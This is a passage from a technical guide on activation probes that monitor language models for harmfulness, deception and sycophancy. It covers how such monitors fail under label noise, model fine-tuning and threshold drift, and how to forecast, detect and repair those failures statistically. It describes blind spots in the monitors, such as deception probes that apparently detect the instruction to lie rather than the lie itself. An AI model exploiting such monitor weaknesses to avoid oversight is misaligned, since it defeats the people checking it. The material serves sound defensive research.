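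Sycophancy labels show how easily a judge and a probe can share an error. In their first round of labelling, Hopkins and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic if the model's answer moved towards the user's opinion. This included some answers that had changed at random, which show the same agreement as real sycophancy. GPT-5 later changed 46% of the labels for one type of sycophancy. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on such labels may learn only the pattern of agreement. That detector would have scored well against the first labels, and the formula would have raised its score further.

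When labels come from the instructions given to a model, a probe can score well by detecting the instruction instead of the deception. In the clean data of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, 29% to 41% of the replies labelled deceptive may have been truthful, because models told to lie sometimes answered correctly. A probe that detected lies perfectly and scored those replies like other truthful ones could reach an AUROC of only about 0.80 to 0.86 against these labels. The paper's probes reached 0.998, so they were probably detecting the instruction to lie. Testing them against labels made from that instruction could not have shown this.

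In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan study label errors that depend on the example. For a broad class of such errors, they prove that a method that, given enough data, learns the best ranking for the noisy labels also learns the best ranking for the true ones. This result is some reassurance about training on machine labels, but it doesn't provide a formula for correcting the AUROC of an existing probe.

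Some hand labelling is therefore hard to avoid. The forecaster can draw 50 texts at random from each labelled class and relabel them carefully without seeing the probe's scores. If 5 of the 50 labelled positives are wrong, the 95% interval for α is about 3% to 22%. With β at 5% and an observed AUROC of 0.78, the corrected AUROC is then between 0.81 and 0.88, before counting any other uncertainty.

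The same hand labels help test whether the judge's errors are independent of the probe's, by showing whether the mislabelled texts have unusual probe scores for their true class. With five errors, only a large difference will show, so it also helps to read the texts and consider whether what misled the judge could also mislead the probe. If it could, the forecaster should drop the correction and compute the AUROC from the hand-labelled texts alone, weighting each by how common its machine label is in the full sample. This estimate will be noisy, but it doesn't require the errors to be independent.

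## Forecasting probe failure after a model update

A frozen probe can also fail because the model changes while the text stays the same. Compressing a model, fine-tuning it or replacing it with a new version can alter the activations that the probe reads. A prompt that was harmful before the update is still harmful afterwards, so the builder can run the old labelled prompts through the new model and measure the frozen probe's AUROC. This makes forecasts much easier to check than when the domain changes, and one labelled dataset can supply outcomes for many updates. Labels for the model's own replies carry over less well, because the new model will write different replies.

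### Fine-tuning does more damage than compression

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, collected 2,520 such outcomes from two models that were already chat assistants, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, Duan trained linear probes to detect four properties of a prompt: harmfulness, high stakes, personal information, and whether a request that sounds dangerous really is. The data for the last property came from XSTest, which contrasts questions such as one about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. Each probe read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five probes per layer on different subsamples of the data.

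Duan then froze the probes and applied twelve updates to the models:

- Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run.
- Three were LoRA fine-tunes, which train small additional matrices and leave the original weights alone. One taught general instruction following, one safe refusal and one the removal of personal information.
- Three merged those same matrices into the weights.
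- One, called QLoRA, did the safety fine-tuning on a quantized model.

Three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen. Each remaining combination of model, property, update, layer and subsample is one cell.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Drops of at least 0.05 | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on type | 1.9% | 0% |
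| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The cells are far from independent. Each set of five differs only in the training subsample, and the merged versions failed in almost exactly the same cells as the LoRA fine-tunes they came from. The fine-tuning figures are therefore in effect based on eight fine-tunes, four per model. Still, the gap between 2% and 43% is very large and appears in both models.

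The update usually left the property about as linearly decodable as before. In 42 cells, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Most of the loss therefore occurred because the old probes' directions fit the updated activations less well.

Some properties were much more fragile than others, partly because their probes started with different AUROCs. The last column of this table shows the AUROC loss we would expect if every update reduced the separation between the classes by the same 18% and the scores were Gaussian.

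| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change, all updates | Drops of at least 0.05 | Change if separation falls by 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | −0.048 |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | −0.040 |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | −0.024 |
| XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | −0.015 |

The calculated losses are in the same order as the measured ones, so a fixed cut-off of 0.05 favours probes that start near the ceiling. But the measured losses differ 17-fold and the calculated ones only threefold, so the personal-information probes must also have lost more of their separation. This may be because two of the updates directly retrained how the model handles personal information.

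### What the predictor learned

Duan also tried to predict each change in AUROC before measuring it. The inputs came in four groups:

- **Metadata:** the model, property, update, update family and layer.
- **Base metrics:** the probe's AUROC, calibration error and recall before the update.
- **Fragility features:** quantities derived from the first two groups, such as how far the AUROC was above the minimum for inclusion, and how the update's purpose relates to the property.
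- **Geometry:** the length of the probe's weight vector, the distance between class means, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, and similar statistics of the old activations.

Because none of these inputs uses the new model's activations, the predictor can't detect when a particular fine-tune has moved them unusually far. It can still learn that safety fine-tuning tends to damage harmfulness probes at certain layers.

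Duan compared the learned predictor with eight lookup tables. A lookup table predicts the average change among earlier cells that match on, say, update, layer and property. If the update is new, the table ignores that column and averages over cells that match on the others. Duan scored both methods by Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted ranking of cells with the true one, and required the learned predictor to score at least 0.05 higher in at least two of four tests.

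| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One property | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |
| One update family | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |

The predictor met the criterion, but missed the margin when tested on a model left out of its training data. The study had two models, so the predictor was trained on only one. Testing on a left-out model is the most relevant test for someone who wants to apply the published results to a different model.

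The largest margin is also less impressive than it looks. LoRA and merged LoRA count as separate families, so when Duan left out either family or a single LoRA update, the predictor could still learn from a near-copy. None of the lookup tables combines the update family with the property and layer, so they couldn't make full use of the near-copies. The reported figure for each test also compares the best of 16 learned configurations with the best of eight tables, which could explain why the margin of 0.053 narrowly exceeded the threshold.

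Most of the predictive power came from metadata, which alone gave a correlation of 0.669. Adding base metrics raised it to 0.678, then fragility features raised it to 0.681 and geometry to 0.703. Geometry's gain of 0.022 was the largest of the three, but still small. Duan gives no uncertainty for these figures and doesn't state which test they come from.

A simpler rule is to recheck probes only after fine-tuning, not after quantization. This skips a third of the checks and misses about 2% of the large drops, because quantization accounts for 840 of the 2,520 cells but only 16 of the 768 large drops. Duan's predictor can order the remaining checks. When only 30% of cells could be checked, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than a lookup table or random choice did.

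If the old labelled prompts are still available, there is little reason to check only some of the probes. Running a thousand prompts through the new model once gives the activations for every layer, and scoring them with the frozen probes takes almost no compute. The predictor is more useful before the update exists, such as when a developer is choosing between fine-tuning plans, or when privacy rules have forced the builder to delete the labelled data. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide what to check first and warns against using it in place of measurement.

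### Realignment from paired activations

A model update provides something that a new domain doesn't: the builder can run the same text through both models and get a pair of activations. From many such pairs, the builder can fit a map A that turns new activations into approximations of the old ones, and then apply the frozen probe to the mapped activations:

score = w·(Ax′) + b

where x′ is the new model's activation. Fitting A requires no labels.

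As a toy example, suppose activations have two entries and the probe reads only the first, so w = (1, 0) and b = 0. An update rotates all activations by 60 degrees. A text that was at (2, 0) moves to (1, 1.73), and its score falls from 2 to 1. Another text moves from (0, 2) to (−1.73, 1), and its score falls from 0 to −1.73. A handful of before-and-after activation pairs is enough to identify the rotation, and rotating the activations back by 60 degrees restores both scores, whatever the labels are.

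Duan tried this on 216 cells, fitting the map on prompts that weren't used in the test. In 105 cells the probe hadn't lost enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. A repair only had to recover half the lost AUROC or raise it above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.69 would count as repaired at 0.71. Typical results were much better. Personal-information probes, for example, had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and their best realigned AUROCs were 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on correct pairing.

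*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar result for models that were still training. Frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map plus a constant, fitted on unlabelled pairs, restored them in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance, and the rest required stretching or shrinking the activations along roughly 16 to 64 directions.

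### Large rotations with little loss

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos found that probes still worked after much larger changes to the model. He trained them on four base models without post-training: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples prepared with its R1 model.

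Tsatsos tested each probe on kinds of XSTest prompt that were missing from its training data. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the base model and its successor, but the frozen probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound toxic, the AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

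Rotation predicted the change poorly. The five rotations above 30 degrees came with changes between −0.011 and +0.010, and the two smallest, about 17 degrees each, came with changes of +0.006 and +0.027. Larger rotations tended to come with slightly worse results on XSTest, but not on OR-Bench. There were only eight cases, and the changes were so small that there was little to predict. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". These rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models, so a 30-degree rotation does not indicate damage specific to the model's representation of harmfulness.

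A simple calculation makes the small losses less surprising. If the two classes form equal, round Gaussian clouds, a probe whose direction is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the available separation. At 35 degrees, it keeps 82%, and its AUROC is at most 0.048 below a refitted probe's, whatever the refitted probe scores. The frozen probes in the reasoning models kept even more of the separation, between 88% and 98%. As with the covariance-weighted cosine, rotation into directions along which the prompts barely vary does little harm.

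The classes were also better separated in the successors. In Qwen2.5-14B, the base model's probe had an AUROC of 0.899, or a separation of about 1.80 spreads, while a probe trained on the chat version scored 0.951, or 2.34 spreads. Because of the rotation, the frozen probe captured only about 87% of that separation. The rise in decodability more than offset this loss, and the frozen probe still reached 2.05 spreads and an AUROC of 0.926. A probe trained on the successor beat the base model's own probe in all eight cases. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found the same for truth in OLMo-3, where probes trained on post-trained versions made fewer errors than those trained on the base model, however many labels they had.

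### Why the two studies might differ

No experiment has varied the differences between the two studies one at a time, so the explanations below are inferences.

**Probe stability depends on the property being probed.** Tsatsos trained only on XSTest, the most stable of Duan's four datasets, where 8% of cells had large drops. On XSTest alone, the two studies nearly agree. But XSTest probes aren't always stable. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on 256 or 512 examples of refusal. Ordinary XSTest probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC on the 3B model and 5 to 8 on the 7B model.

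**The token position a probe reads may also matter.** Duan's probes read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the model is about to start its reply. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the raw text. Fine-tuning on replies could plausibly change the states Duan used more than those Tsatsos used. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, swapped internal states between versions of the same model to locate where post-training had changed its judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. From the middle layers onwards, the change came from states at positions after the text, not from states within it.

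Shire and Kim's results hint that the effect of a model update on a probe also depends on which token positions the probe reads. When they averaged activations over the user's message, moving from OLMo-2's base model to its first fine-tuned version raised a probe's AUROC by 0.003. When they used the last position of the formatted prompt instead, the AUROC fell by 0.048. They also reselected the layer for the last-position probe, so position may not explain the whole difference. A builder can test this with little compute, since a single pass through the model gives the activations at both positions.

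**The choice of layer probably contributes.** Duan used six fixed layers, including poor ones, while Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on training data. In Shire and Kim's experiments, AUROC hardly changed at the chosen layer but fell by up to 0.106 at others, and by up to 0.157 with weaker regularisation. In Tsatsos's models, however, a class-mean direction lost at most 0.030 at any layer, so his result doesn't depend on choosing a good layer.

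The starting point should favour Duan's probes, because Duan's models were already assistants. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across OLMo versions and found cosines of at least 0.998 among the post-trained models, but only 0.72 and 0.83 between base and post-trained models. If rotation were the main cause of failure, moving from a base model to an assistant should do more damage than a small later fine-tune. Turning a base model into an assistant may also make the property easier to read, which would offset the rotation, while a narrow fine-tune of an existing assistant would bring no such gain.

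Duan's narrow fine-tunes may also have rotated the relevant directions further than 35 degrees. If decodability stayed the same, the loss of 0.14 on personal information would require a rotation of about 57 degrees under the round-cloud assumption. Duan doesn't report the angles.

Choosing a different kind of probe can partly avoid the problem. Bakker and Louizos describe each text by its angles to a fixed set of reference texts, using six layers together. On the 7B model, probes on these angles lost at most 1.2 points. The same kind of probe lost 6.5 to 13 points when it used only one layer, so combining layers probably accounted for a large part of the benefit.

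### The threshold can fail when AUROC doesn't

Shire and Kim tested probes for harmful prompts in 18 combinations of a public model update and a dataset. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes failed by Duan's criteria. But with the threshold set for 1% false positives on the old model, the false positive rate at least doubled after the update in ten cases. In the worst case, moving from Mistral-7B's base model to its chat version raised the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one other case, the rate fell by more than half and the probe's recall dropped from 74% to 37%.

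Most of the failures came from updates of base models, and in those tests Shire and Kim prompted the chat models without their usual formatting. The results may therefore overstate the problem for a monitor that already runs on a chat model.

Stored harmless prompts are enough to detect this failure. Shire and Kim took the prompts they had used to set the threshold, ran them through the new model, and estimated the new false positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores. For example, if the scores are Gaussian, a threshold set for 1% false positives is about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises the mean by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above it, and the expected false positive rate is 3.4%.

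Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this check flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on Duan's AUROC cut-offs flagged 2%. The check also cleared 90% of the other cases. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the estimate. Resetting the threshold using the stored prompts brought the average rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine cases from the first half of the study.

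Realignment did not reliably fix the threshold. Ridge regression, a common way to fit the map, left the false positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases tested. A map restricted to rotations and reflections left it off by that much in 13. A builder who realigns a probe should therefore remeasure the false positive rate and reset the threshold if necessary.

### What carries over to new text

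Realignment doesn't work for an ordinary change of domain. It needs pairs of activations from the same text, which share a label even if it is unknown. Source and target domains contain different texts, with no known pairing between them. Matching the mean and covariance of the target activations to those of the source activations doesn't identify the right map, because many maps do this, including some that reverse the probe's direction. By the two-labellings argument, a forecaster can't tell from unlabelled target data which map is right.

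Translation and reformatting are possible exceptions. If the new domain has the same kinds of prompt in another language, the builder can translate source prompts and run both versions through the model. The map would then correct for the change of language, but not for differences in what the new users ask.

In Tsatsos's results, moving the base probes from XSTest to OR-Bench with the model fixed lowered their AUROC by 0.09 to 0.24, while changing the model with the text fixed never lowered it by more than 0.015. The comparison is rough because OR-Bench may be harder. Its harmless prompts are meant to sound toxic, so some of the larger drop may not come from a poor direction match. A threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Good performance through several model updates is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on new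 text.

Duan's approach could in principle predict transfer to a new domain, using the kind of domain change in place of the kind of update, but the training data would be harder to collect. Duan could reuse four labelled datasets for every update, whereas each new domain needs its own labels before it provides even one outcome. With few domains, a lookup table based on similar past transfers is a more realistic starting point than a learned predictor. Geometry added only a small gain, so there is little reason to start with it.

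A model update also makes any forecast about a new domain out of date, because the forecast is based on trial transfers that used the old model's activations. The domains in those trials already have labels, so the builder can repeat the trials on the new model with little work beyond running the texts through it.

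## Checking forecasts on held-out domains

A forecaster can check a forecasting method on held-out domains, which already have labels but were not used to train the probe or build the forecast. The forecaster needs to make the forecasts before seeing the outcomes, because someone who has seen them can nearly always find a score that would have predicted them.

### The order of the steps

1. Write down what the forecast predicts, usually the frozen probe's AUROC on each target, and fix the layer, the way of combining tokens and any rescaling. If the forecast covers recall, fix the code that sets the threshold too.
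2. Choose the measure of success, the baselines, and the margin by which the forecast must beat them.
3. Hold out whole domains. Datasets that share a template, a generator or a pool of prompts count as one domain.
4. Record a number and a range for every held-out transfer, in a file that nobody edits afterwards.
5. Reveal the labels, compute the AUROCs and score the forecast once.

Duan took a similar approach to model updates, fixing the margin in advance and holding out whole updates, properties or models for testing.

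Natarajan and colleagues show how much hindsight can improve measured performance. Choosing one probe for every kind of deception raised AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing a probe for each kind after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. They present the second figure as an upper bound, and some of that gain may be achievable in advance. A forecaster who tries twenty scores and reports the one that fits best gets the same kind of boost, but has no upper bound to compare it with.

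In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-implemented the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and found that the released code didn't match the described method. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across replies, instead of from each reply's average score. With the described method, recall on the roleplaying set fell from 96% to 73.2%. The high detection rates in the original paper are therefore doubtful, though its AUROCs don't depend on the threshold.

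The held-out transfers must also differ in outcome. In Nyoma's test across topics, all six AUROCs were 1.000, so there was no ranking to check a forecast against.

### Ranking sources and ranking targets

Someone choosing training data for a known target needs to rank source domains. Someone with a finished probe, deciding where it is safe to use, needs to rank targets. A forecast can be good at one and useless at the other, as in this invented example:

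| Probe | Easy target, forecast | Easy target, measured | Hard target, forecast | Hard target, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The forecast correctly ranks the easy target first for every probe, but it ranks the three probes in exactly the wrong order on both targets. Pooling all six transfers gives a Spearman correlation of 0.54, which looks like moderate success at ranking both targets and probes. The forecaster should instead compute one correlation per target across probes and one per probe across targets, then average each set separately.

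### Four measures

Spearman's correlation is the correlation between the ranks of the forecasts and the ranks of the outcomes. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. A ranking mistake counts the same at the top of the list as at the bottom.

The weighted version of Kendall's τ gives more weight to mistakes at one end of the ranking. Items are numbered from 1 in their true order, and each pair with ranks r and s has weight 1/r + 1/s. The score is the total weight of the pairs that the forecast orders correctly, minus the weight of the other pairs, divided by the weight of all pairs. With four items, a forecast that swaps only the first two scores 0.52 and one that swaps only the last two scores 0.81, while Spearman's correlation is 0.80 for both. Studies of transferability estimators number from the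 best model, but to warn of failures, the forecaster should number from the worst transfer.

If every forecast is 0.2 too high, the mean absolute error in AUROC reflects this but neither correlation does. Mean absolute error is therefore the measure to use when the decision depends on the AUROC itself. It can't reach zero in practice, because the measured AUROC has sampling error. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.04, even a perfect forecast will appear to be off by about 0.03 on average.

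The last measure is the share of failures caught at a given labelling budget. The forecaster defines a failure in advance, say an AUROC below 0.75, labels the targets with the lowest forecasts until the budget runs out, and calculates what share of all failures were among them. Labelling 30% of the targets at random would catch 30% of the failures on average, so the forecast has to catch more than 30% at that budget.

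### Baselines that cost almost nothing

The first baseline predicts that a probe will do as well on the target domain as on its source domain. Most probes score near the ceiling on their source domain, so these predictions are usually too high and nearly the same for every transfer. Subtracting the average drop seen in past transfers makes the baseline harder to beat.

The second is the mean for each target, which is the average AUROC of the other probes on that target. It reflects how hard the target is and uses nothing about the probe being forecast. Computing it takes target labels, so it can't forecast transfer to a completely new domain. In a test on labelled domains, comparing a forecast with this mean shows whether the forecast captures more than differences in difficulty between targets. For a new target, the nearest substitute is the average over similar past transfers.

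The third is a text-only classifier, trained on the source domain's word counts and tested on the same targets as the probe. It also needs target labels, so it serves as a control once those labels are available. If it fails on the same targets as the probe, differences in wording may explain the probe's failures, and comparing the domains' vocabularies might have predicted them without any activations.

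Text classifiers can be strong within a domain. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreak classifiers that use only counts of words and word pairs. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the text classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUROC for Gemma and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. But text classifiers can transfer worse than probes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that a word-count classifier trained on the same synthetic conversations as the probe did much worse than the probe on the separate evaluation sets. A fair comparison therefore tests how well both transfer after training on equal amounts of data. The amount affects the result: the toxicity classifier in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* scored 0.904 with about 5,000 labels and 0.836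 with 500.

Singh, Hess and Vanschoren give a good reason to take crude baselines seriously in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025). On the usual benchmark of eleven image models, they compared estimators with a fixed list that put larger models first and ignored the target dataset. The list had an average weighted τ of 0.91, compared with 0.57 for LogME, the best estimator. The researchers wrote the list knowing which models tend to win, so it wasn't a blind forecast. But it shows that a ranking can achieve a respectable correlation on that benchmark without any information about the target.

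### Six domains make thirty pairs

Suppose a forecaster has six held-out domains, A to F. After reading some of the texts, but before seeing any labels, the forecaster sorts them into two groups, A–B–C and D–E–F. The forecast is an AUROC of 0.85 for transfer within a group and 0.65 between groups. The invented results are:

| Trained on | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
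| B | 0.80 | – | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | – | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | – | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | – | 0.65 |
| F | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.65 | – |

The forecast is off by 0.05 on the twenty pairs that don't involve F and by 0.20 on the ten that do, so its mean absolute error is 0.10. Predicting each transfer score from the other four probes' average score on the same target gives an error of 0.13. If every probe scored 0.98 on its source domain, predicting 0.98 everywhere would give an error of 0.32.

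Transfers within a group average 0.78 and those between groups 0.58. A t-test that treats the thirty pairs as independent gives a p-value below 0.0001. But the pairs aren't independent, because each domain appears in ten of them, five times as the source and five as the target, so one odd domain affects a third of the table.

A permutation test over domains takes this into account. It asks how often a forecast would fit this well if the domains' names carried no information:

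1. Shuffle the six names in the forecast, moving each domain's row and column together.
2. Recompute the gap between the within-group and between-group averages.
3. Repeat for all 720 orders, and find the share with a gap at least as large as the real one.

Here the 720 orders produce only ten different ways to split six domains into two groups of three. The real split has a gap of 0.20, and each of the other nine has a gap of −0.02. The p-value is therefore 1 in 10, the smallest possible for a forecast of this form with six domains. With ten domains in two groups of five, the smallest possible p-value would be 1 in 126. A forecast that gives a different number for each pair can have a p-value as low as 1 in 720 with six domains.

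The forecaster can put an interval around the error of 0.10 with a bootstrap that resamples domains. In each round, the forecaster draws six domains with replacement, say A, A, C, D, F and F, and averages the errors over every ordered pair of different domains in the draw, counting each pair once for every combination of copies. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the averages gives the interval.

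In this example, a third of the draws leave out F and give an error of 0.05, while draws with three copies of F give 0.16 or more. The interval is 0.05 to 0.17. Treating the pairs as independent would have given 0.07 to 0.13. Even the wider interval is rough, because it is based on only six domains and doesn't account for other kinds of domain.

Published evidence often rests on very few domains. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) plots the cosine between class-mean directions against transfer AUROC for six directional pairs. If those are the six ordered pairs of three datasets, the cosine takes only three different values, and a permutation test cannot give a p-value below 1 in 6. Yoo and Skapars used three targets, so the same limit applies to any ranking of them. Ying and colleagues report an R² of 0.98, but it comes from pairs of only ten datasets.

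### How the set-up changed the winner

By 2022, research on choosing pretrained models had run into similar problems and produced contradictory results, such as those for LogME and LEEP described earlier. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli and colleagues tested how much of the disagreement came from the experimental set-up. They built 715,000 experiments by varying the pool of source models, the target dataset and the measure of success.

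Each comparison took two experiments that differed in only one component and used Kendall's τ to measure how closely their rankings of the estimators agreed. In image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, the average τ was 0.60 when the pool of models changed, 0.53 when the measure changed and 0.23 when the target dataset changed. Rankings were more stable in image classification (0.80, 0.69 and 0.62), but changing the target dataset again lowered agreement the most.

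The winner also depended on the task. The table shows how often each estimator came first.

| Estimator | Choosing source datasets for segmentation | Choosing architectures for classification |
|---|---|---|
| LogME | 56% | 17% |
| H-score | 18% | 3% |
| GBC | 13% | 6% |
| LEEP | 9% | 1% |
| N-LEEP | 4% | 73% |

The 715,000 experiments are far from independent because they recombine about 440 fine-tuned models. They are therefore better evidence about how much results vary within this collection than about which estimator would perform best elsewhere.

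In a third test, Agostinelli and colleagues ranked target tasks for one fixed model, which is closer to predicting where a finished probe will work. They made the tasks by sampling between 2% and 100% of a dataset's classes. Ranking the tasks by number of classes gave an average weighted τ of 0.87, about as good as the best estimators, while LogME scored −0.78. When every task had the same number of classes, the count could not rank them, and LogME's score rose to 0.46. In a collection of probe targets, a simple property such as text length could similarly predict the ranking.

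Later checks have mostly added reasons for caution. Kazemi and colleagues found that the estimators' performance varied between scenarios. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) found that LogME and the H-score correlate highly with each other and weakly with other estimators, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, kept the target dataset fixed and varied only which images they sampled. They scored twelve source models with seven estimators. On 5% samples of a breast-ultrasound dataset (fewer than 30 images each), LogME ranked one model first in four samples and last in the fifth. A forecaster who computes a score on 30 labelled texts should expect similar instability, and can check for it by repeating the calculation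 on several random subsets.

The "true" ranking was unstable too. On the breast set, one model came second or eleventh depending on whether Claßen and colleagues used accuracy or AUROC. On blood-cell images, every model had an AUROC of at least 0.99, so the true ranking reflected tiny differences. The estimators agreed poorly with the true rankings on all eight targets, even when they used all the training data. For probes, it would be sensible to report both the rank correlation and the AUROC lost by following the forecast, because a ranking error hardly matters if the forecast picks a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 when the best one has 0.98.

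### What a hundred labels buy

A forecast competes with labelling a few target texts. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, provide a formula for how precisely a sample measures an AUROC. With n₁ positives, n₀ negatives and an AUROC of A,

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random positives both score above a random negative, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that a random positive scores above two random negatives. With A = 0.85 and 50 texts in each class, Q₁ is 0.739 and Q₂ is 0.781. The variance is then 3.81/2,500 = 0.0015, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.039.

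| Positives | Negatives | Standard error at AUROC 0.85 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.090 | ±0.18 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.077 | ±0.15 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.039 | ±0.08 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.019 | ±0.04 |

Labeling 100 texts is enough to measure the AUROC to within about 0.08 and takes five hours at three minutes a text. The forecast in the six-domain example had a mean absolute error of 0.10, roughly what you would get by measuring the AUROC on five positives and five negatives. Forecasting is worthwhile mainly when there are many target domains to choose among, positives are hard to find, or labels are slow to arrive.

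The formula uses only the AUROC and the sample sizes, not the scores themselves. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with a score-based method on forty datasets. The two agreed closely, and the largest disagreements came from sets with only eight and sixteen positives. The formula also assumes that examples are independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that it may understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from one patient. It may do the same for fifty deceptive replies written from five templates.

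### Spending a small budget

Suppose there are 40 possible target domains, the budget covers labelling 16, and the probe is forecast to fail on eight. Labelling only those eight would show how many of the predicted failures were correct, but not how many failures the forecast missed. The forecaster should therefore label all eight, plus a random eight of the 32 predicted successes.

If the probe fails on six of the first eight targets and one of the second eight, each target in the random sample represents four, so the forecast missed an estimated four failures and caught about six out of ten. The uncertainty is large. One failure in a random sample of eight is compatible with anything from 1 to 15 failures among the 32 targets, so the share caught could be anywhere from 29% to 86%. This estimate is still much more informative than labelling sixteen predicted failures and finding that most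 of them are real.

Within each target, unlabelled texts can make the labels go further. SSME (semi-supervised model evaluation), the method from Shanmugam and colleagues that estimated AUROC to within 3.6 points from 20 labels, works in three steps:

1. Score the labelled texts and about 1,000 unlabelled ones with several classifiers.
2. Estimate how the scores are distributed in each class, by the same alternating steps as the two-component mixture described earlier, but keep the true labels fixed.
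3. Draw labels for the unlabelled texts from those probabilities, compute the AUROC over all the texts, and average over many draws.

By the formula above, an AUROC estimate from ten positives and ten negatives alone would be off by about 7 points on average at an AUROC of 0.85. SSME's benefit shrinks as labels accumulate. With 20 labels, its error was 5.6 times smaller than the error from labels alone, but with 100 it was only 1.6 times smaller. SSME also did worse when it used one classifier at a time. Several probes trained on the same source data may help less, because their mistakes overlap.

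SSME assumes that the labelled and unlabelled texts come from the same distribution. The labelled texts therefore can't be source-domain texts or target texts that the forecaster picked because the probe scored them highly.

### When positives are hard to find

If one request in a thousand is an attack, finding 50 attacks by labelling requests at random takes about 50,000 labels. Labelling the requests that the probe scores highest takes fewer labels, but it finds the attacks the probe already catches.

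Suppose the forecaster labels the top 200 of 10,000 requests and finds eight attacks, then labels a random 500 of the other 9,800 and finds none. Finding none in 500 is compatible with an attack rate of up to about 0.6%, or 59 missed attacks among the 9,800. So the top 200 could contain anywhere from 12% to 100% of all the attacks. More negatives don't solve this, and they hardly improve the AUROC estimate. In the table above, going from 10 negatives to 1,000 reduced the standard error from 0.090 to 0.077.

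It helps to look for positives without using the probe, for example through user reports, keyword searches, a separate monitor or staff who deliberately attack the system. Each method finds some kinds of positives more easily than others, so the forecaster should record the source of each positive and compare the probe's recall across sources. Recall of 90% on attacks found by keyword search and 40% on attacks reported by users would be a warning sign, and an overall average would hide it.

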